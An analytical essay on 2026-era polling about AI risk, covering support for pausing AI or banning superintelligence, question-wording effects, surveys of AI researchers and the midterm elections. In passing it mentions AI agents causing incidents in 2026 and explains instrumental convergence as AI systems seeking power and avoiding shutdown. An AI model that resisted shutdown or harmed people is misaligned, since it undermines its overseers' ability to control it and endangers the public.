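*Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a CBS News poll published on 18 September, found that most Americans wanted companies to slow AI development but not stop it. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

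Also in September, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, released a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders-Casar bill. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported temporarily pausing advanced AI and permanently banning superintelligence, while 25% opposed this. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans.

The CBS and Data for Progress polls may be consistent, even though the bill would stop work that most people in the CBS poll only wanted to slow. Respondents had to answer yes or no to the bill, so the 68% may include people who would most like a slower pace but prefer a pause to the present course. The question also combined a pause with a ban, so anyone who wanted just one of them had to accept or reject both.

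### The trend since 2021

The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, has asked the same question about AI since 2021. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) gives these results, the latest from 3,488 adults:

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
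|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern about AI jumped in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. It has hardly changed since, although AI has become far more capable.

The share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast seems to have grown since 2023. That year the Sentience Institute, a research group, found that 49% thought so and about 3% thought AI was moving too slowly. Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults a similar question in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). It found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 2% too slowly and 19% at about the right pace, while 16% were not sure.

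Polls show no sign of a further rise during 2026. In January about six in ten registered voters told Fox News that the use of AI was moving too quickly. The figure was 71% in an early May poll for *The Economist* by YouGov (2026) and 64% in AP-NORC's late September poll. These pollsters used different samples and wording, so a gap of a few points between them means little. But if the July attack on Hugging Face or Amodei's essay had greatly alarmed the public, AP-NORC's figure should have been higher than both earlier ones.

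Opinions about AI's overall effect have changed more. Gallup's (2026) yearly survey with Bentley University found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, with young adults becoming especially sceptical. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. Quinnipiac's figure for harm is probably higher partly because Gallup also lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good.

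Older people use AI less but are less worried about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 American citizens in February and March and found that 42% expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next decade, while 17% expected a positive effect. In the detailed results, 53% of adults under 30 expected a negative effect, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. Heavy users of AI were less pessimistic than non-users (34% against 46%).

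Polls about a pause have asked about different proposals, but each has found more support than opposition:

| Proposal | Year | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Pause AI development for six months | 2023 | about 60% |
| Pause some kinds of AI research | 2023 | 51% |
| Pause AI that can outperform people at most tasks, until stronger rules exist | 2025 | 67% |
| Pause advanced AI until it is proven safe | 2025 | just under two-thirds |
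| Pause advanced AI until rules exist, and ban superintelligence | 2026 | 68% |

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is the source of the 60% figure for the Future of Life Institute's original proposal. The 51% comes from a survey of 2,444 Americans by the research group Rethink Priorities in spring 2023, in which 25% were opposed. The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,509 adults in July and August 2025 and found 67% in favour, 16% opposed and 17% not sure (*A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*). The other 2025 figure comes from a survey of 2,000 adults that the Future of Life Institute (2025) commissioned that autumn, shortly before publishing its statement on superintelligence.

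### Worry, extinction, slower progress and a legal halt

These survey results measure different views, though campaigners sometimes cite any of them as support for a ban. A person can worry about AI without expecting it to cause human extinction, want slower progress without wanting a law, or support a law for reasons unrelated to extinction.

In a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, 51% of Americans supported a pause, but only 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty years. Even if everyone in the 9% supported a pause, they would make up less than a fifth of its supporters. Most supporters must have had other reasons, or thought that even an unlikely extinction was worth preventing.

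Other surveys suggest some of those reasons. In Pew's February survey, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who took part in the AP-NORC poll, was most worried that self-driving trucks would take his job. A pause in training new models might not save his job, because a company could still put existing technology into its trucks.

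People can also fear an AI takeover and oppose an immediate pause, as Dwarkesh Patel did. A survey that measured only that fear would wrongly suggest that he was likely to support one.

The Future of Life Institute's poll measured support for both slower AI development and a halt in one sample. Nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove it safe. Many people must have supported both, since the two shares add up to well over 100%. Advocates of slower development and advocates of a halt could therefore both cite this poll, relying largely on the same respondents.

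Support for regulation is broader still, but it is weak evidence of support for a halt. In the Annenberg survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In August 2026, 59% of Americans wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026). But someone could want strict rules on how schools or employers use AI without having an opinion on how large a training run should be.

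Many people who want more regulation also doubt that the government can provide it. Pew found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and 59% lacked confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide how advanced AI develops, people most often chose international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies fourth.

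### How wording changes the answers

The answers a poll offers also affect its results. Pew let people say they were not sure about the pace of AI, and 16% did, while almost everyone in AP-NORC's sample chose one of its three answers. The share who said "too fast" was nearly the same in both polls, but AP-NORC found 27% for "about right" and 8% for "too slow", compared with Pew's 19% and 2%. Some people who say they are content with the pace may therefore have no opinion.

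Verasight's question began "Some experts have proposed" and did not mention experts who disagree. It described the pause as temporary, lasting until stronger regulations were in place, and mentioned no drawbacks. People might answer differently if told that the pause could last ten years or delay new medicines.

Many people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them. In an American experiment from the 1970s, the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked one random group of respondents whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60% did. They gave another group the opposite statement, and about 57% agreed.

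Researchers can reduce this problem by including statements on both sides. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked people to rate their agreement, from 1 to 7, with two statements in favour of slowing AI and one against regulation that would slow it. The researchers reversed the score for the opposing statement and averaged all three. Someone who contradicted themselves by answering 6 to everything would get scores of 6, 6 and 2, for an average of 4.7, which is still above the neutral score of 4. The study's measure of support for banning advanced AI used three statements that all favoured a ban, so the same person would score 6 and look like a firm supporter.

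The word "ban" may reduce support for restrictions. In 1940 the pollster Elmo Roper asked half of a sample whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and 62% said it should not. He asked the other half whether the country should forbid such speeches, and only 46% said it should. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, but "forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow." If the same is true of AI, fewer people would support banning superintelligence than would say companies should not be allowed to build it.

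Poll sponsors choose the questions and decide which results to publicise. TechNet (2025), a trade group for technology companies, asked about 2,000 people how concerning it was that adversaries like China could be winning the AI race. Sixty-nine percent were concerned, but the wording suggests that there is a race and that the United States may be losing it. TechNet also asked whether people agreed that a single national standard for AI development was important so that American companies had clear rules and the country stayed competitive, and 69% agreed. The question did not mention that a national standard could override state AI laws, so the result does not show that 69% would support overriding their own state's laws.

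The Future of Life Institute campaigns for restrictions on AI, so it has an interest in finding public support for them. But its estimate of support for a pause is close to Verasight's, and Verasight paid for its own survey. There is therefore no clear sign that sponsorship inflated the Institute's result.

### Mentioning China and other costs

Mentioning China made no obvious difference to Americans' preference for careful AI development in two 2025 polls, although opponents of a halt often argue that thinking about China would change their minds. In December, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. About eight in ten chose careful development, as Balara reports in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025). The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025)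 reports a poll that asked a similar question about businesses without mentioning China. In that poll, 77% preferred getting AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% preferred rapid progress. A proper test would put both versions to random halves of the same sample. The wording of both questions also probably favours caution, because few people would choose to be careless.

In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research reported that a majority of American voters preferred stricter rules for AI even if that meant potentially losing the American lead (*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, 2026).

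But many Americans may not think the United States has a lead to lose. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in June, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought they were about equal, and 33% were not sure. People who think China is already ahead might see little to lose by slowing down, or they might want to speed up to regain the lead. In the same survey, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats.

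A 2024 survey by the conservative group America's New Majority Project was less favourable to a halt. More people agreed than disagreed that the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid AI development at home. The group concluded that the threat from China could weaken support for restrictions, though only a minority of respondents wanted rapid development.

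Support also seems lower when a restriction affects something people can picture. In June 2026 the pollster Morning Consult asked whether the country should stop building data centres to reduce demand for electricity, or continue building them and increase the supply. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (2026) reports that 45% wanted to stop and 38% to continue, a lead of seven points, compared with 43 for the pause in the Data for Progress poll. The comparison is inexact because stopping construction differs from pausing advanced AI, and this question offered more electricity as an alternative.

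Researchers can get more considered answers by explaining a policy before asking about it. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) gave people background information and arguments for and against each AI policy in a survey that took about 20 minutes. This method is more useful for predicting what people would think after a public debate, but less useful for measuring what they think now, since most voters will never spend 20 minutes on the subject.

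### Opinion in other countries

Americans are more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed in 2025, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

British adults also favoured a safety rule more than a ban in a January 2025 YouGov poll commissioned by ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban in Britain. The poll found that 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, while 60% supported outlawing AI smarter than humans.

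People in China seem far more positive about AI than Americans. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services that use AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos surveys people online, so its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes.

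*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) uses a more recent survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Taiwan, Germany and the United States. The paper mainly studies support for military AI, such as weapons that choose their own targets. A person could oppose such weapons and still welcome more capable AI in hospitals, so the answers don't show whether people support halting AI development.

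An international agreement would also require people to accept some loss of national control. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey in several countries that asked people whether their country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces" its sovereignty. The survey measured this separately from whether they saw AI as a risk and whether they thought it needed regulation. A treaty needs support from citizens who hold all three views, and a poll about AI risk alone would overstate how many do.

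Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections, so public opinion would affect a halt differently in China than in the United States. Public optimism about AI could still make a halt less attractive to China's leaders, particularly if the halt slowed economic growth.

### What AI researchers think

The largest survey of AI researchers on extinction risk dates from October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Random groups of respondents answered different versions of the same question.

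One group of 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Another group, which considered only the next 100 years, gave a mean of 14.4%.

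A third version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10%, twice the median for the general question. It should be no higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause such a disaster. Different researchers answered each question, but Grace and colleagues had assigned them at random, so the wording probably explains much of the gap. Describing how a disaster might happen seems to make it feel more likely.

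The researchers' forecasts of AI progress depended on wording even more. On average, they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. They gave the same chance that machines could fully automate every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is a collection of tasks. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the survey but declined after reading the questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He thinks the questions promote the idea that AI threatens human existence. The organisers invited about 20,000 people, and only about 14% took part. If many others declined for the same reason, the published risk estimates are too high.

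Grace and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing response rates across groups, and found that most were similar. That is reassuring about things they could measure, such as where people worked, but they could not know the opinions of those who never answered. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace defends the method, noted in October 2025 that the results of a 2024 survey were still to come. The 2023 answers are a poor guide to what researchers think now because they predate the AI agents that caused the incidents of 2026.

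Survey results depend even more on who is asked than on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, which used a slightly changed version of the general question. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' figure. People who attend an evening event about AI and extinction are probably more worried than most. The same applies to the 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Their signatures show that some employees at the companies are concerned, but not what share.

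*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would have reason to seek power and avoid being shut down. Learning about such arguments may make people more worried, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about them, and a single survey cannot separate the two effects.

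Researchers have been much more divided than the public about the right pace. Grace and colleagues asked them what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's long-term future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. Another survey of AI researchers found in 2025 that 29% thought AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while four in ten did not (Tech Brew, 2025). Some of those four in ten may still have wanted fast progress rather than a slowdown. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a clearer question from Field's survey, which gave experts four options for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can: build it never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible.

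In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of national security professionals, including retired senior officers and former US officials. The Future of Life Institute supported the work. A majority of respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe "at or above" the level they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. This is striking because one might expect this group to put competition with China first. But the majority combines people who think the risk is too high with people who find it only just acceptable and might still want to continue.

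### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

A voter can tell a pollster that AI development should stop and then choose a candidate because of taxes or immigration. Elections give some idea of how much voters care about AI, although many other things affect a vote.

Before the midterms, neither party had a clear advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats to handle it better, 21% trusted the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of how President Trump was dealing with it. In January the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safeguards, polled 2,830 likely voters in contested House districts and also surveyed states with close Senate races. In the Senate states, 55% of voters were more concerned about AI's risks and 19% were more excited about its growth, according to its *New Polling* (2026). Those figures don't show whether anyone would change their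 vote over AI.

Politicians treated a pause on AI and a pause on data centres differently. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that in August leading Democrats who might run for president in 2028 avoided taking a position on Sanders's proposal to pause AI. By then candidates across the political spectrum supported state-level pauses on data centres. Most Democrats who were asked about a data centre pause had rejected it when Sanders first backed it in late 2025, so what is politically acceptable can change within a year.

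A few candidates supported a pause on both AI models and data centre construction, including William Lawrence, the Democratic nominee for a House seat in Michigan. Common Dreams attributes his nomination partly to local fears about data centres.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. The law firm WilmerHale wrote in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It added that groups funded by the AI industry did poorly while groups that favoured AI safety did well.

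The election gives legislators a reason to think they can support AI safety without losing their seats. Few candidates proposed a halt, so the result does not show that voters want one. Someone who voted against a data centre because of its electricity use might not mind if the same company trained its next model in another state.

### Public support and the survival of a halt

Polls are most useful for judging whether a restriction could pass and whether it would last. Support from 63% of Republicans suggests that a pause could have bipartisan backing. Pew's results have been steady since 2023, which suggests that concern about AI is lasting and that a government that imposed a halt could expect many people to remain sympathetic for years.

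Support for the halt itself could still fall once people began to lose money because of it. The survey respondents had not experienced a pause that took away their job at an AI company or shrank their pension fund. Opponents would also spend heavily to change people's minds, and people who had thought little about the subject would be the easiest to persuade.

Who runs the restriction would matter too. Pew found that between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61%, while among Democrats it rose from 54% to 74%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican during that period. A long halt would have to last through several such changes, and after each one, some of its supporters might stop trusting the people in charge.

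The polls cannot settle whether a halt would reduce risk, because that depends on facts that most people have had no reason to study. For example, the effect of an American halt depends heavily on how far ahead the United States is. The researchers and companies that have estimated the gap put the United States ahead by several months, but three times as many Americans think China leads as think the United States does. AI researchers know more about the technology, but the surveys they answered did not include a question comparing the risk with and without a halt.

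Public opinion bears more directly on consent. If Haggstrom is right that most people should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, it matters that so many want to wait, whether or not their fears are accurate. But a large majority for a pause in one country would not oblige people in other countries to accept it.

Public support could also affect the risk indirectly. If companies expected voters to keep supporting a halt, they would have less reason to stockpile chips for when it ended.
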